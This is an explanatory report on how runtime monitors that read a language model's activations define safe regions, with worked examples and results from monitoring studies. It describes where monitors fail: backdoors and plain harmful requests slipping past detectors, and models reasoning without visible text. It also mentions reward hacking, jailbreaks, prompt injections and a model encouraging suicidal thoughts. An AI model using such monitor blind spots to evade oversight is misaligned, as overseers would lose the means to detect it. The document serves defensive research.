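# Learned and Pre-specified Safe Regions in Monitors That Read a Neural Network's Activations

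## What is a safe region in representation space, and how does a monitor use one?

A runtime monitor checks a machine-learning model while the model is in use and can raise an alarm, block an output or correct it. Most monitors for language models read text: the user's request, the model's answer and sometimes the reasoning it writes before answering. Other monitors read the numbers that a neural network computes on the way to its output, and react when those numbers leave the safe region, the set of values that the designers treat as safe. Designers can obtain a safe region by recording the network during ordinary, harmless use and drawing a boundary around the recordings. They can also write down the condition for safety in advance, as engineers do when they set limits on a machine's speed or temperature.

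### Activations, and why a monitor might read them

A neural network consists of layers, each of which takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and computes a new list. The list, or vector, that one layer computes for one input is called an activation or hidden state. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) writes the activation at layer i as f⁽ⁱ⁾(x) = g⁽ⁱ⁾(… g⁽²⁾(g⁽¹⁾(x))), where x is the input and each g stands for one layer. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a separate activation for every token at every layer. In models with seven or eight billion parameters, each activation typically contains three to eight thousand numbers, according to *GAVEL* (2026), a proposal for rule-based monitoring.

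The activations of a layer form a vector of d numbers, which can be treated as a point in a d-dimensional space. This is the layer's representation space, and every layer of every model has its own. Further training can move the points. Duan (2026) points out in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* that an activation monitor is therefore tied to one version of a model, whereas a text monitor carries over to another model more easily.

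One reason to accept that dependence is that text may leave out what matters. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that developers typically have one frontier model review another's actions and reasoning text, and that several of the properties that make such review work are weakening. In the institute's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. For earlier models the limit was about six minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. A text monitor cannot inspect reasoning that never becomes text, but the computation still has to pass through the network's layers.

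It sometimes leaves a readable trace there, but whether it does in a given case is an empirical question. The interpretability company Goodfire found an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task by cheating at it. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect this signal, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations.

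The other reasons for reading activations are speed and cost. *AERIC* (2026) describes a "same-pass" monitor, which decides at each token using only quantities the model has already computed while generating, so it can raise an alarm before the answer is complete. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, note that having a second language model of comparable size read every exchange could double the running cost. A probe reuses activations the model has already computed, and they estimate that it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model monitor. Their findings informed the probes that Google now uses against requests for help with cyberattacks. However, in a matched comparison, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, found that specialised text monitors were somewhat more accurate than probes, though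 probes were much cheaper.

### Score, threshold and response

Nearly all these monitors reduce an activation z to a single number, the score s(z), with higher values for more suspicious points. The threshold τ is the score above which the monitor raises an alarm. The safe region is then

R = { z : s(z) ≤ τ },

the set of all activations that the monitor lets pass without an alarm. In the statistical literature on anomalies, which Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, survey, the score often comes from a probability density. If p(z) measures how densely normal data occupy the neighbourhood of z, a designer can take s(z) = −log p(z), so that sparsely populated places score high.

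A conversation yields thousands of activations, one per token, so a monitor needs a way to combine their scores. Averaging is the simplest, but a short harmful passage in a long harmless document barely changes the average. One of the probes that Kramár and colleagues tested instead takes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest.

Designers must separately decide what the system does when a point leaves the region. It can alert a person or start an automated safeguard, the two uses that AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) mentions. It can also block the output. Guan and colleagues withheld the responses that a probe flagged in a model whose safety training had worn off during later, harmless training. The success rate of attempts to talk the model into harmful answers fell from 0.500 to 0.042. A system can instead have the model rewrite the response, or it can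 alter the activation itself during generation, which researchers call steering. Correcting answers while the model is generating them also changes some answers that needed no correction. *SafeRI* (2026) reports a false activation rate between 3.87% and 7.95% on safe material for its own detector, which triggers an intervention while the answer is still in progress.

*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) lists further responses for vehicles and other machines: switching to a simpler controller, saving the case for the next round of design, or ignoring the alarm if the error does not affect what the vehicle does. It also mentions that a monitor strict enough to raise a warning on every input would make the network perfectly safe but useless.

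### Where the boundary comes from

Calling a monitor "learned" or "rule-based" tends to conflate three choices: where the boundary's shape comes from, where the threshold comes from, and what gives the coordinates their meaning.

This report names safe regions by how their shape is determined. A benign-fitted region is estimated only from activations recorded during behaviour that designers take to be benign. A label-fitted region has a boundary trained on examples labelled safe and harmful, as in the Gemini probes. An imposed region is defined by a condition that people write down in advance. Designers usually fit regions because they usually have no written condition to use. Ruff and colleagues observe that the law of normal behaviour is known only in a few settings, such as certain laws of physics, and that users can sometimes specify it, as legislators do. Nobody has such a specification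 for most learned components, and Bensalem and colleagues cite the slogan that "data is the new specification".

The threshold τ need not be set with the same data as the region's shape. A common procedure takes a calibration set, i.e., held-out examples not used to fit the boundary, and sets τ so that, for example, 1% of the benign ones fall outside. Designers who have harmful examples can use them too. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested 24 monitors of image classifiers against nine threats each, including blurred pictures, unfamiliar objects and deliberate attacks. Thresholds worked best when tuned on ordinary data together with examples of the threat being tested. Without those examples, tuning on ordinary data alone worked at least as well as using a pool of other threats. So when a boundary is fitted to benign data but its threshold is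 tuned with harmful examples, those examples may account for part of its measured success, and the region is no longer strictly benign-fitted.

People can fit an ellipsoid around recorded activations without knowing what the numbers in the vector stand for, but they need to know this to write a rule. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, consider rules over raw neuron values opaque and uninformative for system safety. The usual remedy is to build rules from concept detectors, which are probes that detect whether a named concept is present. *GAVEL* lets users state rules over such named elements. A monitor for aircraft in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) discards a prediction if the network's activations lack the meaningful features the prediction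 should be based on. The detectors involve machine learning, but the region still counts as imposed because people chose the condition that the detectors' readings must meet.

### Ten points and three boundaries

A made-up two-dimensional example shows how the three kinds of region differ. Suppose two concept detectors read one layer of a company's AI assistant. The first detector's reading, z₁, is higher when the text contains passwords, and the second's, z₂, is higher when the assistant is sending data to an outside address. The company has six recordings of harmless work, with (z₁, z₂) at (1, 2), (2, 2), (4, 2), (5, 2), (3, 1) and (3, 3), and four of password theft, at (6, 4), (8, 4), (7, 3) and (7, 5).

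A benign-fitted region is fitted to the six harmless points alone, without the thefts. Their mean is (3, 2), and they vary more in z₁ than in z₂. Mahalanobis distance accounts for this by measuring distance from the mean in units of the data's own spread in each direction. Squaring and rescaling it gives the score (z₁ − 3)²/5 + (z₂ − 2)². The highest score among the six points is 1, and using that as the threshold makes the region an ellipse that just contains them all. The choice of an ellipse is an assumption. Wu and colleagues instead use boxes that run from the smallest to the largest value in each dimension. A box around the same six points would include the corner (5, 3), which lies outside the ellipse.

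A label-fitted region uses all ten points. One of the simplest training methods computes the mean of each group, here (3, 2) and (7, 4), and draws a boundary halfway between them, perpendicular to the line connecting them. The monitor then raises an alarm when 2z₁ + z₂ exceeds 13. Most actual probes use logistic regression or a small neural network, but the principle is similar.

The company's security officer defines the imposed region without looking at any recordings, by writing a rule against sending passwords to outside addresses. In terms of the detectors, the monitor raises an alarm when z₁ is above 4 and z₂ is above 2.5.

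On the ten points the three monitors agree completely, with six passes and four alarms. New points separate them.

| New activation | Ellipse (alarm above 1) | Line (alarm above 13) | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 6) | 16: alarm | 12: pass | pass |
| (4.5, 2.6) | 0.81: pass | 11.6: pass | alarm |
| (7, 1) | 4.2: alarm | 15: alarm | pass |

At (3, 6), a lot of data is going out with few passwords in it, as in a nightly backup. The ellipse raises an alarm only because the company never recorded a backup. At (4.5, 2.6), some passwords are leaving the company, but both readings are within the range of ordinary work, and only the rule catches it. The point (7, 1) could be a manual on password policy that isn't being sent anywhere. Training made the line twice as sensitive to passwords as to outgoing data, because passwords better distinguished the four thefts from the harmless recordings. The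 rule can also fail, since it depends on the accuracy of the two detectors and would miss a theft at (4.5, 2.4), so these examples don't show that it is the best of the three.

### Counting errors

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign cases that raise an alarm, and the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful cases that do. Suppose a test contains five benign cases with scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.3, and four harmful ones with scores 0.8, 1.1, 1.6 and 2.0. At a threshold of 1, one of the five benign cases raises an alarm, so the FPR is 20%. Three of the four harmful cases also raise one, so the TPR is 75%. Raising the threshold to 1.5 lowers the FPR to zero and the TPR to 50%. How many false alarms an operator can tolerate depends on the use.

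AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random benign one. The test above has 4 × 5 = 20 pairs, and the harmful case scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. Guessing would give 0.5. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it measures how well the scores rank the cases but not whether anyone can find a good threshold. For example, Guan and colleagues' best probe by this measure reached an AUROC of 0.982, against 0.996 for the best text monitor. But when they set the probe's threshold for an FPR of 1% on the calibration set, its FPR on the test set was 3.9%, with a TPR of 89.6%.

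### Unusual is not the same as forbidden

These regions are hard to compare mainly because they test for different properties. A benign-fitted region tests whether an activation resembles a trusted set, meaning examples on which the model is known or assumed to behave normally. An imposed region tests whether a condition holds. The two tests may agree, but an activation can also differ from the trusted set without being forbidden, or be forbidden even though it resembles the trusted set. The backup and the leaked passwords in the example illustrate these two cases.

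Out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors for image classifiers flag inputs drawn from a different distribution than the training data. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) measured how many of a network's mistakes a perfect OOD detector would catch. The paper simulated this detector using the known origin of each picture, for 27 datasets and two networks. Even when the OOD pictures showed objects that the network had never learned to name, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of the mistakes, because the network also makes mistakes on pictures just like its training data. When the pictures were instead altered, for example in blur or brightness, the detector caught fewer mistakes and rejected many pictures that the network had classified correctly. A classifier's mistakes are easy to define, but for an assistant, people first have to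 decide what is forbidden.

Each kind of region therefore rests on a different assumption about distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build a monitor and the data it reads in use. An imposed region assumes that people named the danger beforehand and that the detectors still recognise it. A region learned from labelled examples assumes that future harm will look like past harm. The assumption behind a region fitted only to benign examples is harder to see, because no harmful examples are used to build it. *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection (2020)* states that the classic methods implicitly treat anomalies as uniformly distributed over the whole space. Harmful activations may not be spread out that way. If stealing passwords produces the same activations as routine work, those activations lie inside the ellipse, and more recordings of routine work give no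 reason to move the boundary.

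## How is a safe region fitted to observed benign behaviour?

To fit a safe region to benign recordings, designers must choose how to measure similarity to those recordings and how much difference to allow. Researchers first developed methods for this on image classifiers, and recent monitors for language models still use many parts of those methods.

### On/off patterns

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, built an early monitor of this kind with automated driving in mind. It relies on ReLU, a function that many networks apply to each neuron's value. ReLU keeps positive values and replaces the rest with zero. The monitor records a 1 for each neuron whose value is above zero and a 0 for each of the others, so a layer of 40 neurons gives a string of 40 digits. For each class, it stores the strings of all the training images that the network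 classified correctly. When the network classifies a new image, the monitor raises an alarm if the image's string is not among those stored for the predicted class.

Forty neurons allow about a trillion different strings, so even ordinary new images will often produce one that no training image did. Cheng and colleagues therefore widened the stored set into a "comfort zone" that also contains every string within a chosen Hamming distance γ of a stored one, meaning that the two differ in at most γ positions. If the only stored string is 001 and γ is 1, the comfort zone consists of 001, 101, 011 and 000.

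They tested the monitor on 10,000 handwritten digits from outside the training data, of which the network misclassified 119. Converted from the published percentages to counts, the results were:

| γ | Alarms | Alarms on misclassified digits | Share of the 119 mistakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 69% |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 37% |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 16% |

Widening the region produces fewer alarms, and a larger share of them are for real mistakes, but the monitor then misses most mistakes. Cheng and colleagues choose the width, γ, by measuring these effects on held-out images with known labels. The region's shape therefore depends only on correct behaviour, but its width also depends on examples of errors.

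They argue that such a monitor should be easier to certify than a statistical one because its alarms are always genuine. Its alarms are genuine only in the sense that the pattern is new. At γ = 0, the network had classified the digit correctly in 684 of the 766 alarms.

### Boxes

An on/off pattern doesn't show how strongly a neuron responds, and large sets of patterns can take a lot of memory. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, ran out of memory when they tried the method on a layer of 84 neurons. They recorded each neuron's smallest and largest value instead, which takes two numbers per neuron however many images there are.

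A box makes no assumption about how the values are spread between its limits, but it has to enclose all of them. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023), a tutorial, points out that a single box can therefore also take in unfamiliar inputs. Henzinger and colleagues reduced this problem by sorting the activations of each class into clusters and drawing a box around each cluster. In a small example from Wu and colleagues, a single box around five points has an area of 0.72. Three of the points lie along its left edge and the other two near the bottom, and separate boxes around these two clusters have a combined area of 0.09.

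Henzinger and colleagues also tried other shapes. Balls were too coarse, because a ball has the same radius in every direction and some neurons vary much more than others. Octagons, which are boxes with extra diagonal limits, fit the data more tightly but are slow to check. Boxes in four layers detected more images of unknown classes than octagons in one layer, with fewer false alarms, and took 2 seconds, compared with 121 for the octagons.

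A box monitor never raises an alarm on the examples used to build it. Henzinger and colleagues take false alarms on new examples as a sign that the monitor needs more data. How much more depends on the number of neurons. If a new benign example comes from the same source as the n benign recordings, its value for any one neuron is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 values, so it falls outside the recorded range with a probability of about 2/(n + 1). With 40 neurons and 6,000 recordings, an average of 0.013 neurons are out of range per image, which means at most one false alarm in about 75 images. With 4,096 neurons and 200 recordings, both realistic numbers for a language-model monitor, the average is 41, and a strict box would probably reject almost every benign prompt.

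Designers can loosen a box by extending its limits, as Henzinger and colleagues did by 10% for a traffic-sign network with fewer than 1,000 training images per class. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* describes another option, which is to allow a fixed number of neurons to fall out of range. Wu and colleagues added a second set of boxes around the activations from misclassified inputs, and their monitor returns "uncertain" when a new activation lies in both sets. This makes the region label-fitted, because its shape depends on examples of errors.

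### Mahalanobis distance

A plain box gives a yes or no answer and treats every neuron separately. Mahalanobis distance gives a graded score and can account for neurons that vary together. For an activation z and benign recordings with mean μ, it is

M(z) = √( (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) ),

where Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each coordinate varies and how closely each pair varies together. If the coordinates vary independently, the formula simplifies. Each coordinate's deviation from the mean is divided by its standard deviation σ, and the results are combined like the sides of a right triangle:

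M(z)² = ((z₁ − μ₁)/σ₁)² + ((z₂ − μ₂)/σ₂)² + …

Suppose the mean is (0, 0) and the standard deviations are 1 and 0.1. The point (2, 0) is two standard deviations away in the first direction, so its Mahalanobis distance is 2. The point (0.5, 0.5) is much closer to the mean in Euclidean distance, at about 0.7, but its second coordinate is five standard deviations out, so its Mahalanobis distance is √(0.5² + 5²), or about 5.0. A monitor with a threshold of 3 would therefore flag (0.5, 0.5) but not (2, 0).

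Correlations can affect the distance just as much. Suppose two coordinates each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the mean in each coordinate, but the first has a distance of about 2.1 and the second about 8.9, because the second breaks the usual relationship between the coordinates.

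Directions with little benign variation dominate the score because the formula divides by their small standard deviations. In the example, a deviation in the second coordinate counts ten times as much as an equal deviation in the first. There is evidence that this emphasis is useful. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) sorted the 512 directions in a classifier's final features by how much the training data varied along them. The top nine were enough to classify inputs with 94.1% accuracy, while the other 503 gave 20.5%. But unfamiliar and deliberately manipulated inputs varied more than ordinary data even in directions that contribute little to classification. One plausible explanation is that activations barely vary along these directions on familiar data, but nothing in training keeps them from varying on other inputs.

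The same emphasis on low-variance directions makes the score unreliable. If a small sample gave an estimated standard deviation of 0.05 instead of 0.1 in such a direction, the distance of (0.5, 0.5) would double to about 10. A harmless but unfamiliar input can also move an activation in a low-variance direction and get the same high score as a harmful one.

Distances also grow with the number of coordinates. Each coordinate of a typical benign activation adds about 1 to the squared distance, so in a layer with 4,096 coordinates the typical distance is around √4,096 = 64. Designers therefore can't use a fixed rule such as "more than three standard deviations" and have to find out how large the distance normally is.

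### Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting

In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) apply Mahalanobis distance twice, first within each layer and then across layers. Their method, LCF, needs 200 clean examples and no harmful ones.

1. **Differences between layers.** LCF reads the model once, after it has processed the prompt and before it writes anything. It takes the activation h of the last token at every layer ℓ and computes the change from each layer to the next, δ_ℓ = h_(ℓ+1) − h_ℓ. The idea is that on ordinary prompts these changes are small and regular, while an attack has to redirect the computation somewhere.
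2. **Normalisation within a layer.** It subtracts the mean change over the clean examples, divides each dimension by its standard deviation and takes the length of the result. This gives one score per layer, s_ℓ = ‖(δ_ℓ − μ_ℓ)/σ_ℓ‖, which is the simplified Mahalanobis distance above.
3. **A common scale.** Some layers normally have higher scores than others. LCF therefore subtracts each layer's average clean score and divides by the standard deviation of those scores. The result is a z-score, z_ℓ, for each layer.
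4. **Combination across layers.** A second Mahalanobis distance turns the z-scores of all the layers into a single number, D. This one uses the full covariance matrix, so it can pick up a moderate deviation spread over several layers. Two hundred examples are few for estimating how 28 to 48 layers vary together, and chance correlations would distort the result. LCF reduces them with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, a standard method that blends the estimated matrix with a much simpler one.
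5. **A leave-one-out threshold.** An example used to fit a region tends to look more normal than a new one. To correct for this, LCF refits step 4 without each clean example in turn and then scores that example. It sets the threshold so that 10% of these scores lie above it.

In one published example, Llama-3-8B receives an email about a payment, along with a question about the amount. D is 3.52, below the threshold of 5.15. When the same email also contains an instruction to answer in a cipher, D rises to 19.02, and the system returns a fixed safe message instead of an answer.

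Min and colleagues tested LCF on four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, starting with backdoors. A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker trains into a model so that it appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as a particular word. The researchers combined seven kinds of trigger with two target behaviours, negative answers and refusals, giving 14 cases per model. The triggers almost always worked without a monitor, but with LCF an average of only 0.7% of attacks succeeded on Gemma-2-9B, 0.9% on Qwen2.5-7B, 1.3% on Qwen2.5-14B and 4.2% on Llama-3-8B.

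The averages for Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3-8B each leave out one case. In both cases, clean and triggered activations nearly overlapped, and LCF let through about 77% of the attacks. The Llama-3 model had learned to produce backdoor-like answers even without the trigger. Including these cases raises the averages to 6.8% for Qwen2.5-14B and 9.4% for Llama-3-8B. Min and colleagues exclude them because LCF assumes that a backdoor stays inactive on clean inputs. But they also intend LCF for people who don't know whether their model is compromised. These users can't tell in advance whether the assumption holds, so the higher averages are a fairer guide to what they should expect.

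The other tests used models without backdoors. Some prompts were jailbreaks, which try to get around a model's safety training. Others contained prompt injections, i.e., instructions hidden in material that the model is supposed to process. LCF detected the following shares:

| Input | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak telling the model it is an unrestricted AI | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
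| Jailbreak with a computer-generated gibberish suffix | 65.5% | 84.5% | 99% | 99% |
| Jailbreak with milder role-play | 62% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Harmful request without a jailbreak | 27% | 65% | 61% | 92% |
| Injected text instruction | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Malicious code injected into an email | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Malicious code injected into a programming question | 43% | 88% | 91% | 100% |

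LCF detects attacks best when they look out of place. For example, code stands out more in an email than in a question about code. Of the inputs in the table, plainly worded harmful requests were the hardest to detect on all four models. On Llama-3, LCF separated these requests from benign ones with an AUROC of 0.647. LLMScan, a detector trained on labelled attacks, reached 0.986, so the activations did contain the relevant information. LCF was also close to chance at distinguishing a model's wrong answers from its right ones on a test of common misconceptions, with an AUROC between 0.475 and 0.580 on three models.

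Reading every layer helped because different attacks affected different layers. Jailbreaks mostly disturbed early layers, prompt injections mostly middle ones, and backdoors usually later ones. A version that read only one layer near the end was slightly better on Gemma-2, but on Qwen2.5-7B it missed 14.2% of backdoor attacks on average, while the full method missed 0.9%.

The method's drawback is a high rate of false alarms. The threshold was set for an FPR of 10%, but the average was 12.5% to 15.7% on the backdoor tests, depending on the model, 13% to 22% on the jailbreak tests, and 13% to 19% on the prompt-injection tests. Min and colleagues attribute the excess to random variation in a sample of 200, but random variation should also push the rate below 10% fairly often, and the FPR was above 10% in 53 of the 56 backdoor cases. The leave-one-out procedure probably contributes, because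 it repeats only step 4. The example being scored has already influenced the averages and standard deviations in steps 2 and 3, so it still looks somewhat more normal than a new prompt would.

### Activation capping

Designers can also use a fitted region to correct activations instead of raising an alarm. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) do this in *The Assistant Axis* to keep a chatbot in its usual role. They had three open models answer the same questions as themselves and as 275 characters, including an editor, a jester and a ghost. At each layer, they subtracted the average activation for the characters from the average for the default assistant to get a direction v, the Assistant Axis. The projection ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far an activation h lies towards the assistant's end of this axis.

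In simulated conversations about coding or writing, the projection stayed in the assistant's usual range. It fell when users discussed emotional problems or pressed the model about its own consciousness. In one such conversation, Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

Activation capping prevents the projection from falling below a minimum τ:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

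If v has length 1 and τ is 5, an activation with a projection of 8 stays as it is, because the minimum of 3 and 0 is 0. If the projection is 3, the minimum of −2 and 0 is −2, so the formula adds 2v and the projection becomes 5. The part of h orthogonal to v doesn't change. The safe region is thus the half of the representation space where the projection is at least τ. Its boundary is flat, and the formula moves any activation outside the region to the nearest point on that boundary.

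Lu and colleagues chose τ by testing the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the projections of 912,000 recorded responses. The 25th gave the best balance between preventing harmful answers and preserving the models' abilities. Activation capping uses an observed range, but its safe region is not fitted strictly to benign behaviour. The recordings included responses in which the models played other characters, so the "normal range" covers more than the assistant's normal behaviour. The direction v comes from comparing two labelled groups, and jailbreak results helped to decide the percentile.

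The default assistant's average response had a projection close to the chosen τ, so many ordinary responses must fall below it, and an alarm with this threshold would go off often. Such a strict threshold can still work for a correction, because the correction moves an activation just below τ only slightly.

On prompts that use a persona to elicit harmful answers, capping reduced the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60% in Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Capping did not lower overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The effect required capping several layers together, 8 of 64 in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama. Lu and colleagues chose these settings based on results from the same kinds of test, so the reduction might be smaller on new attacks. The persona prompts succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time in uncapped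 models, so more than a quarter would still work after a 60% reduction.

Distance from the assistant is at best a rough guide to harm. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but a model playing the demon was more willing to answer harmful questions. A model's position on the axis correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with its rate of harmful answers in the next turn. Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, suggests monitoring this position to detect drift, as well as capping it. Such a monitor would also flag harmless role-play.

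Which tokens the monitor reads also matters. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) repeated one of the conversations with Qwen 3 32B and capped activations only while the model was writing. This kept the model's turns near the assistant's end of the axis. But while the model was reading the user's messages, the projection hardly depended on which persona had been answering. A range recorded from responses may therefore mean something different for user messages, though Lu and colleagues capped activations on both.

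### Clean data, coverage and shape

Anyone who fits a region to recordings assumes that they contain only benign behaviour. In the earlier example of an assistant with access to passwords, the box around the six harmless points runs from 1 to 5 in the first dimension and from 1 to 3 in the second. If someone mistakes the theft at (8, 4) for routine work, the box expands to include it and two of the other three thefts. A percentile threshold is less sensitive to a single bad recording because it doesn't have to enclose every point, but it doesn't help if misbehaviour is common in the recordings, as in the example of the Llama-3 model that misbehaved without its trigger.

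The recordings must also cover the range of benign use. LCF's prompt-injection results depend on calibration with clean emails or programming questions like those in the test, and a general set of instructions did not work as a substitute. Even a much larger collection may not be enough. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) fitted detectors to about 206,000 safe examples for each of six language models. When they added two unfamiliar kinds of harmless text to the test, the AUROC of one of their best detectors fell to between 0.265 and 0.750. On three of the models it was below 0.5, meaning harmful cases usually scored lower than benign ones. A correction fitted with 1% of the harmful data and 1% of the unfamiliar benign data raised the AUROC to at least 0.962, but the detector no longer relied on benign examples alone.

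Finally, the region's shape has to suit the data. A single ellipse, as in Mahalanobis distance, fits poorly if benign activations form several separate groups. Chen and colleagues designed a detector for this situation. It first passes activations through a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses each activation as a small number of active features. It then sorts the safe examples into clusters, keeps only the features that are most often active, and measures a new example's distance from the nearest cluster centre. In the typical cluster for Llama 3, the safe data was fairly simple, with 22 directions accounting for 90% of the variation across 16,384 features.

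No shape was best on every model. In the standard test, without the unfamiliar text, this detector reached an AUROC of 0.937 on Llama 3, ahead of Mahalanobis distance at 0.913. On Qwen3, a mixture of several ellipses reached 0.942, against 0.915 and 0.914 for the other two. Deep SVDD, which trains a new network to pack the benign data into a small ball, reached at most 0.665 on any model and was often worse than guessing.

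These differences are small compared with the gap between benign-fitted regions and a probe trained on labelled harmful examples, at least at a low false positive rate. At a rate of 5%, the best benign-fitted detector for each of the five larger models caught between 45.7% and 72.5% of harmful cases. The probe caught between 90.5% and 96.4%, though Chen and colleagues treat it as an upper limit because it was trained on examples of harm.

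## How can a safe region be imposed by a rule written in advance?

A company can write a rule that its assistant must not threaten people about their taxes. To turn the rule into a safe region, designers train concept detectors for threats and taxes, then apply the rule to the detectors' readings. Robot designers do much the same with rules such as "don't spill the contents", but they also have to recognise when a spill has become unavoidable.

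### Rules over named concepts

*GAVEL* applies this idea to language models. It borrows the idea from computer security, where organisations share detection rules for tools such as Snort, which inspects network traffic. *GAVEL* proposes sharing rules about a model's internal activity in the same way.

These rules use 23 "cognitive elements", each naming something a model may be doing or dealing with as it writes. Seven are instructions to the user, such as to click a link or send money. Three are tasks: creating content, building trust and writing database queries. Six are behaviours, such as threatening or posing as a human, and the other seven are topics, such as taxation or payment tools.

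To train a detector for these elements, the developers had GPT-4.1 generate 300 short texts for each one. A typical text for "threaten" is "You will regret this unless you pay me." They then asked the monitored model to think about the element while revising the text, and recorded its activations for every token it wrote. This gave more accurate detectors than feeding the texts to the model.

The developers record activations from the attention part of layers 13 to 26 of Mistral-7B, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and stack them together. When they used values from each layer's feed-forward network instead, the average true positive rate fell from 95.5% to 82.3%, and the rate for racist content fell from 100% to 31%.

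A single small network learns to recognise all 23 elements from these recordings. For each new token it outputs 23 probabilities, which need not add up to 1, so it can report several elements at once. Each training text illustrates only one element, but the detector also works on combinations. In 54% of the malicious conversations it caught, at least one token had several active elements.

The system keeps a presence vector, a list of 23 zeros and ones. An entry becomes 1 when its element's probability exceeds its threshold at any token within a chosen window. The developers usually let the window cover the whole conversation, so an entry that becomes 1 stays at 1.

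A rule is a Boolean formula over this list, using AND, OR and NOT. For example, the phishing rule raises an alarm if the model is creating content AND the conversation contains personal information, an instruction to click OR a request to provide something. The system can respond to an alarm by stopping the model, replacing its answer with a fixed text or steering its activations, although the developers tested only detection. Monitoring added 0.21 milliseconds to the 31.8 that Mistral-7B took for each token.

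### The tax-scam rule in four conversations

The rule against tax scams is "threaten AND taxation". Here is what it does in four invented conversations, assuming that the detector reads each of them correctly:

| What the assistant does | Taxation | Threaten | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poses as a tax officer and says the police will come unless the person pays today | 1 | 1 | alarm |
| Explains how to ask for more time to file a tax return | 1 | 0 | pass |
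| Writes a kidnapper's ransom note for a novel, then explains a tax form | 1 | 1 | alarm |
| Poses as a tax officer, promises a refund and asks for bank details | 1 | 0 | pass |

The first two results are what the rule's author intended. The third is a false alarm, because AND requires only that both elements occur in the window, even if the threat is unrelated to tax. A shorter window would let this conversation pass, but it could miss a scammer who mentions the tax bill early and makes the threat much later. The rule misses the fourth conversation, which is a scam without a threat. The rule for e-commerce scams might catch it, since it checks for personal information, payment tools and an instruction to the user.

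The second conversation becomes harder to classify if the assistant also mentions that late filers pay a fine. The definition of "threaten" covers intimidation with legal or tax consequences, so the detector has to distinguish a warning from a threat. The rule doesn't separate the two, so the distinction depends on what the detector learned from its training texts.

The developers also define a graded score for rules that join elements with AND. It is the geometric mean of the k required elements' probabilities:

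S = (P₁ × P₂ × … × P_k)^(1/k).

The score is the geometric mean of the detector's outputs, so a single missing element keeps it low. If the detector gives 0.95 for taxation and 0.90 for threaten, the score is √(0.95 × 0.90), or about 0.92. If it gives 0.98 for taxation and 0.02 for threaten, the score is 0.14, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.50.

The presence vector accumulates over the conversation, so the safe region depends on what came earlier and is not a fixed set of points in one representation space. A sentence about tax returns can pass in one conversation but complete a rule, with the same activations, in another that already contained a threat.

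### How well the rules worked

The developers tested nine kinds of misuse: phishing, malicious database commands, encouragement of delusions, anti-LGBTQ content, election propaganda, racism, and tax, romance and e-commerce scams. For each category, GPT-4.1 generated 150 misuse conversations of 7 to 18 exchanges and 500 closely related benign conversations. For racism, the benign conversations included questions about the history and culture of particular ethnic groups. The developers set aside 50 misuse conversations per category to choose thresholds. GPT-5 checked the data.

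The table shows averages over the nine categories on Mistral-7B, as given in *GAVEL*. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of harmful cases that raise an alarm and the share of benign cases that pass.

| Monitor | AUROC | Balanced accuracy | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules over cognitive elements | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Activation classifier trained on the nine categories | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.07 |
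| Llama Guard 4 (reads text) | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool (reads text) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

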